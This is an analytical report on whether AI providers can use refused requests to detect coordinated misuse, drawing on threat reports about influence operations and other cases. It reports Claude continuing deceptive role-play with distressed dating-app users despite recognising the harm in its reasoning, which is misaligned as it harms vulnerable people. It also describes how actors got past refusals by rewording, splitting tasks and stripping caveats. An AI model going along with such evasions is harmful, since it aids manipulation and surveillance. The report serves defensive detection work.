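# Using refused AI requests to detect coordinated misuse campaigns

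## What a refused request can tell a provider

Companies that run large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forbid certain uses, including writing malicious software, helping to make biological weapons and spreading election misinformation. Requests for such things are usually refused, meaning that the model declines them, wholly or partly, or a separate filter stops them. One refusal reveals very little about the user, but the provider can compare refusals across accounts. If many accounts trigger the same refusal in the same odd way, a single person or organisation may be behind them all. That person or organisation may be running an influence operation (an attempt to manipulate public opinion while hiding who is behind it) or systematically testing which requests get through. How useful refusals are for detecting such activity depends on what causes them.

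### What happens to a request

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the company released GPT-6 Astra, lists safeguards that include refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection that runs after the fact. A classifier is a model that sorts requests or answers into categories such as allowed and prohibited.

A trained refusal comes from the model itself, usually as ordinary prose with an apology, a reason and perhaps an offer of safer help. Some refusals are only partial. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's safeguards, it counted replies that did not substantively answer the question as "soft" refusals. Refusals in prose carry no label that a computer could count, so *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), a study of which topics models decline to handle, compiled a list of typical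 refusal phrases and searched the answers for them. GPT-4.1 refused only in prose, while the newer GPT-5 also returned error codes.

Blocks come from a separate classifier, regardless of how the model would have replied. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the mechanism for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches one of these subjects. If so, a slower reasoning model places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For riskier uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the answer until a second check has finished. A block leaves a more structured record than a refusal written in prose. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request to one of its Claude models returns the stop reason "refusal"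 and, in most cases, a policy category such as cyber or biology. The user may still get an answer, because the system can pass the request to a less capable model.

A flag is a mark that an automated system puts on a request or account for possible misuse, whether or not the model answered. The conversation continues, and the user may not notice the flag. At OpenAI, accounts that reach set risk thresholds may get deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review.

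These signals often differ for the same request. A classifier can miss a request that the model then refuses, and the model can fully answer a request that was flagged. A refusal or a block shows users roughly which requests are disallowed, so anyone testing the safeguards learns something from each one, but they learn nothing from a silent flag. Because a flag doesn't interrupt the user, a provider can flag requests on slight suspicion, which makes a single flag weak evidence.

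### Campaigns and isolated misuse

If someone asks a model once how to get into a former partner's email, a refusal may well end that attempt at misuse. A campaign is misuse directed by one person or organisation towards one aim, through one or more accounts. Whoever runs it still has that aim after a refusal, so they keep working towards it, and they can split the work into pieces that look harmless on their own. OpenAI assesses cybersecurity risk "at the operation and campaign level" because a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole.

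The best-documented early examples come from Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that summarises conversations and groups similar ones together. In one group, many accounts requested search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. In another group, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw the model into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic generally does not remove an account for one violation of that sort, but it removed these because they were coordinated. Clio found both networks by comparing the content of conversations, refused or not, so the cases show that comparing accounts is useful but not how much refusals add.

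Comparing refused requests might reveal coordination that a single conversation would not. In an invented example, twelve accounts each ask a model to write a short comment about a planned harbour in the voice of a named local resident. The model declines to impersonate a real person, so each account receives one refusal. A reviewer who opened any one of these conversations would see no reason to investigate, since the user could be a student, a satirist or a campaigner in a hurry. But all twelve requests follow the same unusual template, with seven headings in the same order, a field for "warmth, 1 to 9" and the same misspelling in the fourth heading. Twelve people working independently would be very unlikely to produce the same template.

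The match makes it very likely that the requests' template came from a common source, but different people could have sent them, because the template could come from a course handout or a popular forum post. The provider now has a good reason to investigate, but the match doesn't prove misuse and isn't yet a good reason to ban anybody.

### Innocent reasons for a refusal

People run into refusals for many reasons. Some are curious what the model will do. Novelists want a poisoner who knows about poisons, journalists paste in extremist material to have it explained, and security researchers study the same flaws that criminals look for. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that benign work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can set off its classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues found that the company's 2024 classifiers had also wrongly flagged people asking for help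 with their résumés, probably because résumés are full of personal details, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics.

A count of refusals reflects the provider's settings as well as the user's conduct. Many refusals of harmless requests are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, a "safety margin" that makes dangerous ones less likely to slip through. The company went further in biology, launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. A user who asked about the same kinds of laboratory results in July and September could have gone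 from many refusals to almost none.

A refusal can also reflect the provider's existing suspicion of an account. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it has assessed as higher risk, so Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from them. Such an account will get more refusals than before even if its owner does nothing new, and an analyst who treats the increase as new evidence would count the original suspicion twice.

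Software can also multiply refusals or cause them. Developers who build on Claude can name up to three fallback models, to which the system automatically sends a declined request. If a developer names three and every model declines, one question produces four refusals. Anthropic also has a classifier that stops requests for the model's internal reasoning, and the company warns that a prompt can trigger it just by including a field named "reasoning" for the model to fill in. If a developer published a template with such a field and others adopted it, many unrelated accounts would receive the same refusal on the same template. From the outside, they would look very much like the twelve accounts with their harbour.

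For these reasons, Tamkin and colleagues treated Clio's groups as leads, and Anthropic took no automatic action against accounts based on a group alone. Mistakes affect more people on a larger service. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, or roughly one reversal for every ten appeals. Tens of thousands of people lost access through decisions that the company later reversed, though the figures do not give an error rate, because the bans had many different grounds and most of the banned users never appealed.

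### Whether refusals are worth collecting

Refused requests are useful mainly because they can show what a person wanted before the model has given them much help, if any. By the time anyone reviews an answered request, the answer may already have helped somebody do harm. A refused request is imperfect evidence of intent, since people misdescribe their purposes and a classifier has only their words to go on, but repeated requests are more informative. OpenAI expects that somebody trying to misuse a model in biology would need tailored help repeatedly, across many steps, and it lists repeated attempts to get such help among the patterns that can lead to action against an account. Most curious users give up after a refusal or two, while organised ones have a reason to return. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophisticated and persistent actors continuously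 test the company's safeguards.

Refusals are also cheap to obtain. The safeguard has already fired, and the provider has already borne the cost of running it, so all that remains is to keep the result. (Making use of the result is another matter: investigators' time is expensive, and so is a wrongful ban.)

Some refusals deserve more weight than others, and Anthropic's billing rules give some indication of which. Anthropic normally doesn't charge for a request that it blocks before the model has written anything, but it does charge for blocks concerning biology, the development of competing AI models and the extraction of the model's reasoning. It says that charging disrupts large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it measures few false positives in these categories, meaning cases where a classifier fires on something it was not meant to stop. Blocks for cybersecurity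 remain free. A biology block should therefore count for more than a cybersecurity block, though perhaps not much more. The biology classifier also stops professional virology and toxicology on purpose, so it can correctly block a question from a virologist with honest intentions.

But refusals are an incomplete sample of misuse, because they include only what the safeguards recognised. No single conversation in the keyword network that Clio found broke a rule, so safeguards had little to refuse. Tamkin and colleagues also found that Anthropic's classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when users asked for a translation of it, and that they flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Safeguards have improved since, but they still miss some requests. In SecureBio's test, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the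 requests it should have refused, and the rest would have left no refusal for a provider to examine.

The actors a provider most needs to detect probably trigger the fewest refusals. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. The number of refusals also depends on the model. On one set of prompts written to defeat the safeguards against hacking, Astra refused 91.5% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, so the same attacker would have triggered far fewer refusals on the older model. A provider that looked only at refusals would mostly find clumsy campaigns and might conclude that campaigns are generally clumsy. This is a strong objection to relying on refusals alone but a much weaker one to collecting them alongside other signals, because collecting them takes few resources.

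Fraud investigators face the same difficulty, and three of their terms help separate its parts. The base rate is the share of all accounts that belong to campaigns. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to campaigns, and recall is the share of campaign accounts that get flagged. Novelists and automatic retries lower precision, while careful actors lower recall. A provider that loosens its criteria to catch more careful actors will usually flag more novelists as well. Campaigns are rare, and when the base rate is very low, most flagged accounts will be innocent even if the signal seldom misfires. SecureBio also reported that Astra allowed 95.3% of benign requests, but one cannot calculate precision from that figure without knowing how many benign requests arrive for every harmful one. In the invented example, the refusals alone would have had very poor precision, and it was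 the shared template that made them worth investigating.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse of Claude, describes the team's work as a sequence: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen the safeguards, and share the findings. Refusals belong to detection. Before relying on them, a provider should check whether publicly documented campaigns left any refusals behind. If they did, the provider has to record refusals in a form that allows comparison, link accounts that seem to belong together, rank the resulting leads so that its few investigators see the best ones first, and learn to tell systematic probing from ordinary persistence. Investigation, action against accounts and the sharing of findings come after these steps. Other users' privacy limits what the provider can do from the first stored record onwards. The provider also has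 to keep measuring what it still catches, because organised actors change their habits once they learn how they were detected.

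## What public threat reports show about refusals as leads

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports describing misuse that their investigators have found and stopped. These reports are the main public evidence on whether a refusal can serve as a lead, meaning a signal that justifies an investigation but does not prove misuse. Several influence operations in the 2026 reports involved refused requests. But where OpenAI and Anthropic explain how they discovered an influence operation, they never credit a refusal, though their explanations are often too vague to rule out that one contributed.

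### The refused plan against Sanae Takaichi

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives the most detailed public description of a refusal in an influence operation. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user wrote about "cyber special operations", a term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party and against foreign opponents.

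In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The draft plan had six parts: negative comments about Takaichi, criticism of her stance on immigration, complaints about the cost of living, accusations of far-right leanings, anger about American tariffs, and favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped sending requests for a while.

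At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on a campaign against Takaichi that was already running. The report covered five of the six themes from the refused draft, omitting Inner Mongolia, and added new operational details, such as a claim that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without its models.

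The status report also named hashtags that OpenAI's investigators could search for. They found one of them, meaning "right-wing symbiont", in small quantities on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October, next to memes on the themes in the plan. Many of the accounts that posted it were created in the same weeks. In November a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag appeared, and one YouTube channel used both versions under the same video. Few people saw the posts. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within a few days.

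The refused request alone could have shown a reviewer the target, the themes and the user's wish to run the campaign covertly. The user sent it about two weeks before reporting that the campaign was under way, early enough for OpenAI to warn social media companies if someone had read it at once. But the request did not show whether the user had the means to carry out the plan, and someone studying propaganda might have typed something similar.

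Everything about how the campaign was carried out, and nearly everything about the organisation behind it, came from later requests, which ChatGPT answered. The user mainly edited status reports, which covered much more than Takaichi. They mentioned 300 operators in the user's province, similar teams in other provinces, more than 100 tactics, and Chinese AI models running on the teams' own computers. One update reported over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts had drawn over 300 shares or comments.

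A request that the model answered also connected the user to an older operation. The user used the phrase "pro-Japan exhibition hall" to describe a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The same phrase was the logo of revealscum.com, which OpenAI had linked in May 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation.

By comparing the refused draft with the later status report, OpenAI could see that the user had planned the campaign as well as written about it, and which parts of the plan remained. A provider that had deleted the refused request could not have made that comparison.

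OpenAI does not state how it found the account. The refusal may have caught an investigator's attention in October, or the status reports may have done so later. The case is therefore weak evidence for leaving such accounts open after a refusal, even though OpenAI would probably never have seen the status reports if it had banned the user immediately. Because the case involves a single account, it supports comparing one user's requests over time but does not show how much one can learn by comparing refusals across accounts.

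### How investigators found the influence operations

Anthropic gives a starting point for each of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report, although usually in only a few words.

| Operation | Starting point, according to Anthropic | Refusals mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic: Russian propaganda through a local radio station | Tip from the investigative group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner | Yes |
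| Six continents: about 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Ongoing investigations into influence operations in the region | No |
| Malaysia: an election-manipulation platform sold by an Istanbul company | Internal detections | Yes, at several points |
| Russian state media: four accounts producing news copy | Internal detections | No |
| Iran: three accounts working for state propaganda institutions | Internal investigations | No |
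| Bangladesh: automated fake news favouring the Awami League party | Internal investigations | No |
| Iranian opposition: impersonation and propaganda aligned with the exiled group MEK | Internal investigations | No |
| Kenya: batches of political posts posing as public opinion | Tip from OpenAI | No |
| United Arab Emirates: a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Internal investigations | No |

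Two operations came to light through outside tips, two through "internal detections" and five through "internal investigations". Only the outside tips rule out a refusal as the starting point, so refusals could have started anywhere from none to seven of the nine cases. Anthropic writes that planning a campaign, choosing targets and writing the material "produce signals that our systems are trained to detect", but it does not list the signals, which might include refusals, flags on answered requests, or technical data about accounts. "Internal investigations" is even vaguer, because it leaves out what prompted each investigation.

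Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic says that a blocked grant application for virus research led investigators to a covert access platform. Because Anthropic was willing to disclose that an investigation began with a block, its silence about refusals in the influence cases is slightly more informative. The comparison is imperfect because the blocked application proposed research that could make a virus more dangerous, whereas political persuasion is an ordinary use of a language model. A refusal involving political persuasion probably gives investigators less reason to look further.

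OpenAI's later reports cover five more operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, described two clusters of accounts from China, one posting about data centres and electricity prices and the other about tariffs and technology. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, described the promotion of a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October, covered the Russian "Dark Clark" and the Iranian "Bogus Bylines".

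Google's reports cover a wider range of threats and draw on different evidence. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) uses the company's own research, information from its Gemini models, and the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that responds to break-ins at other organisations. The September edition (2026) also covers influence operators, as Mitchell (2026) noted in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*.

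In the next table, "not stated" means that the company gives no starting point, while "not established" leaves open whether it gives one.

| Report | Operation | Starting point | Refusals mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | "Cyber special operations" | Not stated | Yes |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | "No Bell": Russian articles about African politics | Lead from Meta | No |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | "Trolling Stone": comments defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Not stated | No |
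| OpenAI, February 2026 | "Fish Food": posts for the Russian network Rybar | Not stated | No |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | "Data Center Bandwagon" | Not stated | Yes |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | "Tech and Tariffs" | Not stated | No, but one answer left out part of what the user wanted |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | International Burke Institute | An investigation into AI-generated posts; its trigger is not stated | No |
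| OpenAI, October 2026 | "Dark Clark" | Not established | Not established |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines" | Not established | Not established |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Influence operations | Not established for single cases | Not established |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, September 2026 | Influence operations | Not established | Not established |

When OpenAI and Anthropic say precisely how an investigation began, it began with an outside tip. OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that the company investigated after a lead from Meta, and its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a fraud investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp.

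Tips may look more important in the reports than they are in practice, because a company loses nothing by thanking a partner, but describing its own detection system would help the next actor avoid it. Even so, tips clearly help providers find campaigns they have missed or not yet recognised. The people who send them usually see what a campaign publishes, such as fake pages or radio broadcasts, and little of that appears in a provider's own records.

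### Refusals inside known campaigns

The Central African case suggests why a single refused request can give an investigator better grounds for concern than many answered ones. A Russian-speaking actor in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had set up in 2017. Most of it read like the work of an ordinary local journalist. But the actor also asked Claude to name real individuals as militants, to draw security action against them. Claude refused this request, which few journalists would have an innocent reason to make.

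Nevertheless, Anthropic began its review after the tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, which had investigated the station's origins and helped confirm who was involved. Anthropic does not say when the refusal happened. It would count as a missed lead only if it came before the tip and nobody had read it, but it may have happened while investigators were already watching.

The actor responded to the refusal by attributing the accusations to anonymous sources. Similarly, when the actor used Claude to score the station's staff for political loyalty, Claude pointed out the political weighting, and the actor kept it under a neutral name. Claude hadn't refused anything in that exchange, so a record of refusals would have missed it. In the Russian state-media operation, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the actor told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Both actors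 ignored an explicit objection, which is arguably as revealing as a refusal but harder to count.

In the Malaysian case, Claude repeatedly refused requests from a customer building a platform to influence elections. The platform had about a thousand fake X accounts and a system that used census and voter data to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Claude identified one document as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation. Each time, the customer negotiated milder wording and kept building the same platform.

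Of the nine cases, this is the one where a refusal seems most likely to have contributed to discovery. Anthropic found the account through internal detections and mentions the refusals immediately afterwards, when describing how it disrupted the operation. But it does not connect the two, and the platform gave Anthropic other things to detect, such as the actor's request for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account.

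The refusals in both cases also gave limited protection, because they stopped particular requests while the operations continued. The Central African operation reached a real audience. Anthropic placed it in Category Four of the Breakout Scale, which ranks the reach of influence operations from One to Six, because the station broadcast the material daily and local news outlets carried it. The Malaysian platform reached only Category Two.

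According to OpenAI's June report, the "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, and the model refused to produce personal attacks. The user behind the "cyber special operations" had earlier described efforts to harass Li, but in material that ChatGPT agreed to edit. A provider sorting requests by target would therefore have grouped the two cases together only if it included requests that were not refused.

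The shared target would not prove that the June accounts and the earlier user had the same operator. OpenAI thinks the June accounts probably belonged to the social media team of a private company serving provincial governments, while the earlier user was associated with law enforcement. Both may have been following the same official priorities.

The case of the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts is more ambiguous. They asked for a system that would monitor what "key persons" wrote online and send alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but offered no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI does not call this a refusal, and it would belong in a provider's record of refused requests only if the provider counts answers that leave out the harmful part as refusals.

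Some of the clearest refusals in Anthropic's report are outside the influence cases. One Iranian actor used free accounts across 16 single-user organisations to develop malware to target people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten requests that were malicious on their face, but did less well when the actor divided the work into small, ordinary-looking programming tasks across later sessions. Refusals of requests with similar aims on several accounts would be a good reason to examine those accounts together. Anthropic does not say whether it found this actor's accounts that way.

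In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude at first refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. The user tried again and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. Anyone who checked only the first request would have concluded that the safeguard worked. The refusal was useful to an investigator mainly as a lead to the next request.

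### Campaigns with little to refuse

A dating-app network that Anthropic labels GTG-15001 shows that a campaign can grow large without triggering refusals. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, but about three quarters of the profiles were characters played by Claude. The rest belonged to real people the studio paid to make video calls and do other things Claude could not. Customers bought in-app coins to keep talking.

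Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these artificial characters talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, or nearly 170,000 a day. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion or role-play app. No single exchange showed the payment scheme or the deception, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

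In a few of the sampled exchanges, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued to take part. Some of these exchanges involved customers who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress. A provider could have obtained a few leads from them by monitoring the model's reasoning, but collecting only refusals would have left it with nothing to examine.

Anthropic does not state how it discovered the network, but it does say that most of the accounts belonged to networks of resellers. These services pass customers' requests to a model through accounts they control, and Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through its general detection of account abuse. For a campaign like this, how the accounts were created and used is probably a better lead than anything in the conversations. The same is true of large groups of accounts that collect a model's answers to train a rival model,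 since most of their questions are harmless.

The "Dark Clark" campaign gave ChatGPT little to refuse for a different reason. Its Russian operators worked to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. But they appear to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports on their work for unnamed superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Tidying up a progress report is among the most common tasks that office workers give a language model. The content might alarm a reader who understands it, but the task itself gives a model little reason to refuse.

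Much of the campaign's public material came from people. The operators used an invented persona to control a research organisation called the Social Research Center, and recruited staff in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these staff wrote much of what the centre published, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, which a safeguard might have recognised.

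The operation was still unusually successful. OpenAI rated it Category Five, the highest level of any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators of "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation exposed at the same time, had ChatGPT edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real media outlets then published under the names of invented journalists, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). Editing an opinion article and writing a cover letter to an editor are also ordinary tasks that are harmless when the author is real.

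The Kenyan operation looked even more like ordinary business. One actor asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts that would look like spontaneous public comment. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was breaking apart. The actor used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands. A model that refused the political posts because of their form would also have to refuse a lot of routine marketing.

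Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case. It investigated because OpenAI had told it about "recidivist" activity, meaning that someone OpenAI had already removed was using OpenAI's service again.

The Bangladeshi case is a reason not to assume that openly dishonest operations provoke more refusals. Its operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and generated news with a program named "fake_news_3.py". Each run requested 15 headlines, three detailed invented stories and 15 descriptions for pictures. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, so Claude must have completed about a hundred batches. Anthropic may have left out some refusals, but if so, they did not prevent a great deal of output.

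In all these campaigns, most of the deception was in who would post the text, under what name and to whom, rather than in the individual request. A model given only the request often cannot distinguish deceptive use from honest use.

### How reliable the companies' reports are

The threat reports are a poor basis for estimating what share of misuse campaigns trigger refusals. The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic states that its examples are the most notable and novel ones and do not represent typical misuse. An actor who gave up after a refusal on the first day would make an unremarkable case, so the reports probably omit campaigns that refusals stopped early. They also omit campaigns that triggered no safeguards and went unnoticed. The first gap makes the share look too low and the second makes it look too high, and nobody outside the companies can tell which effect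 is larger.

The reports also rarely include the numbers needed to judge refusals as leads: how many accounts had similar refusals, how many of those the company investigated, and how many turned out to be innocent. The influence cases include none of these. Anthropic comes closest in its chapter on biology. It examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A similar figure for refused political requests would be more useful than several more case studies.

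Commercial and political interests affect what the companies emphasise. In the June report, for example, OpenAI described a campaign against data centres, on which its business depends, and a related network that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) added in its headline that the operation "achieved basically nothing". OpenAI itself rated the campaign Category One, the lowest level, and acknowledged that the operators were exploiting a legitimate public debate. Even so, publishing the case associated criticism of data centres with Chinese propaganda, which suited OpenAI's interests.

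Anthropic has an interest in some of its conclusions. It argues from its biology cases that providers need to retain data and verify who their users are, which would justify collecting more information about customers. The company may be right, but it is advocating a policy as well as reporting findings. Its admissions of failure deserve more trust because they make the company look worse. After describing the Chinese surveillance cases, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" and that in one case Claude had complied across many sessions without intervention.

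These incentives apply to refusals in particular. A refusal makes a model look safe, so a company has good reason to mention one when it can. Seven of Anthropic's nine influence cases mention no refusals, which may therefore mean there were few, or none worth mentioning. Companies have much less reason to reveal that an account kept getting refusals for months before anyone looked at it, though counting missed leads would require that information.

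Operators are another source of error because they have a motive to exaggerate in status reports to their superiors. Much of what OpenAI knows about the "cyber special operations" and "Dark Clark" comes from such reports, and OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot prove or disprove all of the Chinese user's claims. Anthropic has the same problem with the Malaysian platform, because the figure of millions of views for one official's account comes from the platform's own dashboards.

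Both companies try to check such claims against public evidence, and outsiders can repeat some of the checks. The rare hashtag against Takaichi is strong evidence because it appeared in the user's status report and on public websites in the same weeks. In another status report, the user described spreading a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such obituaries in October 2023, long before OpenAI published anything about the user. OpenAI also identified five accounts on the social network Bluesky that impersonated another dissident. All five were created on the same day, and anyone could confirm the date with a free online tool.

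Readers can check even more in the case of the International Burke Institute. OpenAI reviewed 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Fortune (2026) treated OpenAI's account as a claim and noted that the institute's website was still online, so readers could compare the articles with the originals. OpenAI could not verify how the Russian operators were related to several real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute, and it left that question open.

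Anthropic publishes technical indicators that other investigators can search for, including domain names, social media accounts and hosting addresses. For the French advertising agency, these include an identifier that ties about 70 apparently independent news sites to one operator. Anthropic also found a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that exactly matched text Claude had generated.

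Rival companies sometimes corroborate each other as well. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked the actor behind "A2Z", one of the company's earlier cases, to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. OpenAI could make the connection because Anthropic had published enough detail.

These checks give good reason to believe that the main campaigns existed and that many of the public posts were part of them. They provide much less support for claims about what happened inside ChatGPT or Claude. An outsider who finds the hashtag still cannot see the request that ChatGPT refused two weeks earlier, the date an employee first read it, or the other users who received similar refusals. Only the companies can check the facts that matter most for judging whether refusals make good leads.

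A provider could check whether refusals are useful leads by looking back at campaigns it first learned about from outside tips. Accounts in these campaigns make a fairer test than accounts its own safeguards flagged, because refusals played no part in finding them. The provider would count the refusals each account received before the tip and compare those counts with the counts for a sample of ordinary accounts doing similar work, such as marketing or journalism. It would have to exclude refusals that came after its investigators began restricting the accounts. It would also need to have kept the refused requests, their dates and the reasons for each refusal.

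## Recording refusals so that they can be compared

A provider can compare refusals across accounts and months only if it stores the same facts about each one. When Anthropic blocks a request, it already gives the customer some of these facts, including the policy category, a written explanation, and a list of any attempts by fallback models. However, the category is empty when the block fits none of the named policy areas, and the wording of the explanation can change. An internal record needs more fields, filled in the same way each time.

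### What the record contains

This table shows what a provider might store about one of the twelve invented accounts that requested comments about a harbour.

| Field | Invented entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 09:12:40 | Puts events in order and reveals bursts |
| Account and organisation | Account 4471, no organisation | Shows whether one customer or many caused a rise |
| Product | Chat app | Separates products with different safeguards |
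| Model version | The exact version, not just the public name | Separates changes in the model from changes in users |
| Safeguard | The model's own refusal | Separates safeguards with different error rates |
| Policy category | Impersonation | Lets staff compare similar requests |
| Confidence score | 0.62 | Separates clear cases from borderline ones |
| Outcome | Direct refusal | Allows a stricter or looser definition of refusal later |
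| Summary | Wants a comment on a planned harbour in a named resident's voice; template with seven headings | Lets staff compare requests without reading whole conversations |
| What the user did next | Removed the name after 40 seconds; the model then answered | Shows whether the user gave up or got round the refusal |

The product matters because the same model can behave differently from one product to another. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a model version that refused all fifteen times it was asked to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. Through the API, the interface that developers' programs use, the same version returned a score of 25 every time.

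The safeguard field has to cover classifier blocks, refusals in prose, and the errors that Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists for input that fails a validation check. A classifier block arrives as a successful response, so a team that monitors only error rates will miss it. A missing answer is not always a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, Claude sometimes returns an empty response after using a tool because it has treated its turn as finished.

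The confidence score is a classifier's estimate of how likely the request is to break the rules, and it is useful even when the model itself refused. If the provider lowers the score at which the classifier blocks requests, refusals rise immediately, but an analyst with the stored scores can recalculate the total under the old threshold. Scores from different classifiers are not directly comparable, so the record should also name the classifier's version.

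### Why refusals are hard to count

Searching answers for typical refusal phrases takes little compute but is unreliable. It can miss a refusal that politely changes the subject, and it can flag an answer that opens with an apology and then helps. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared two detection methods with human labels on the answers to 50 harmful instructions. A phrase list found 36% of the refusals, while a small safety model found 84%. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), by contrast, a phrase-based detector counted more refusals than the human annotators did, and it agreed with their majority verdict on 80% of 200 answers.

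A provider can combine phrase matching with labelling by a language model. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used hand-checked phrases to pick out the obvious refusals, about 72% of all responses, and passed the rest to a language model. Using a model to label every response is also affordable. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, labelled chat logs this way for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would spend $30,000 a day. But the labelling model can also refuse. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to label 34 of 800 answers, and a person had to label them. A provider that dropped such cases might leave some of the most harmful requests out of its count.

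Even people disagree about how to label partial refusals. Three annotators labelled answers for *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) and were divided over those that stated a limitation and then gave some help. Papers also define partial refusal differently. If a model adds an ethical disclaimer but carries out the request, *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias* counts a partial refusal, while *SomaliBench Eval* counts full compliance.

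The refusal rate depends heavily on which responses count as refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models and sorted the responses into five levels: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. The refusal rate was 30.2% if only direct and indirect refusals counted, and 47.3% if partial compliance and unusable responses counted too. A provider that stores the level, instead of a yes or no, can change its definition later without relabelling old responses. *RefusalBench* also recorded the reason for each refusal, which separates refusals on safety grounds from claims that the task is beyond the model's abilities.

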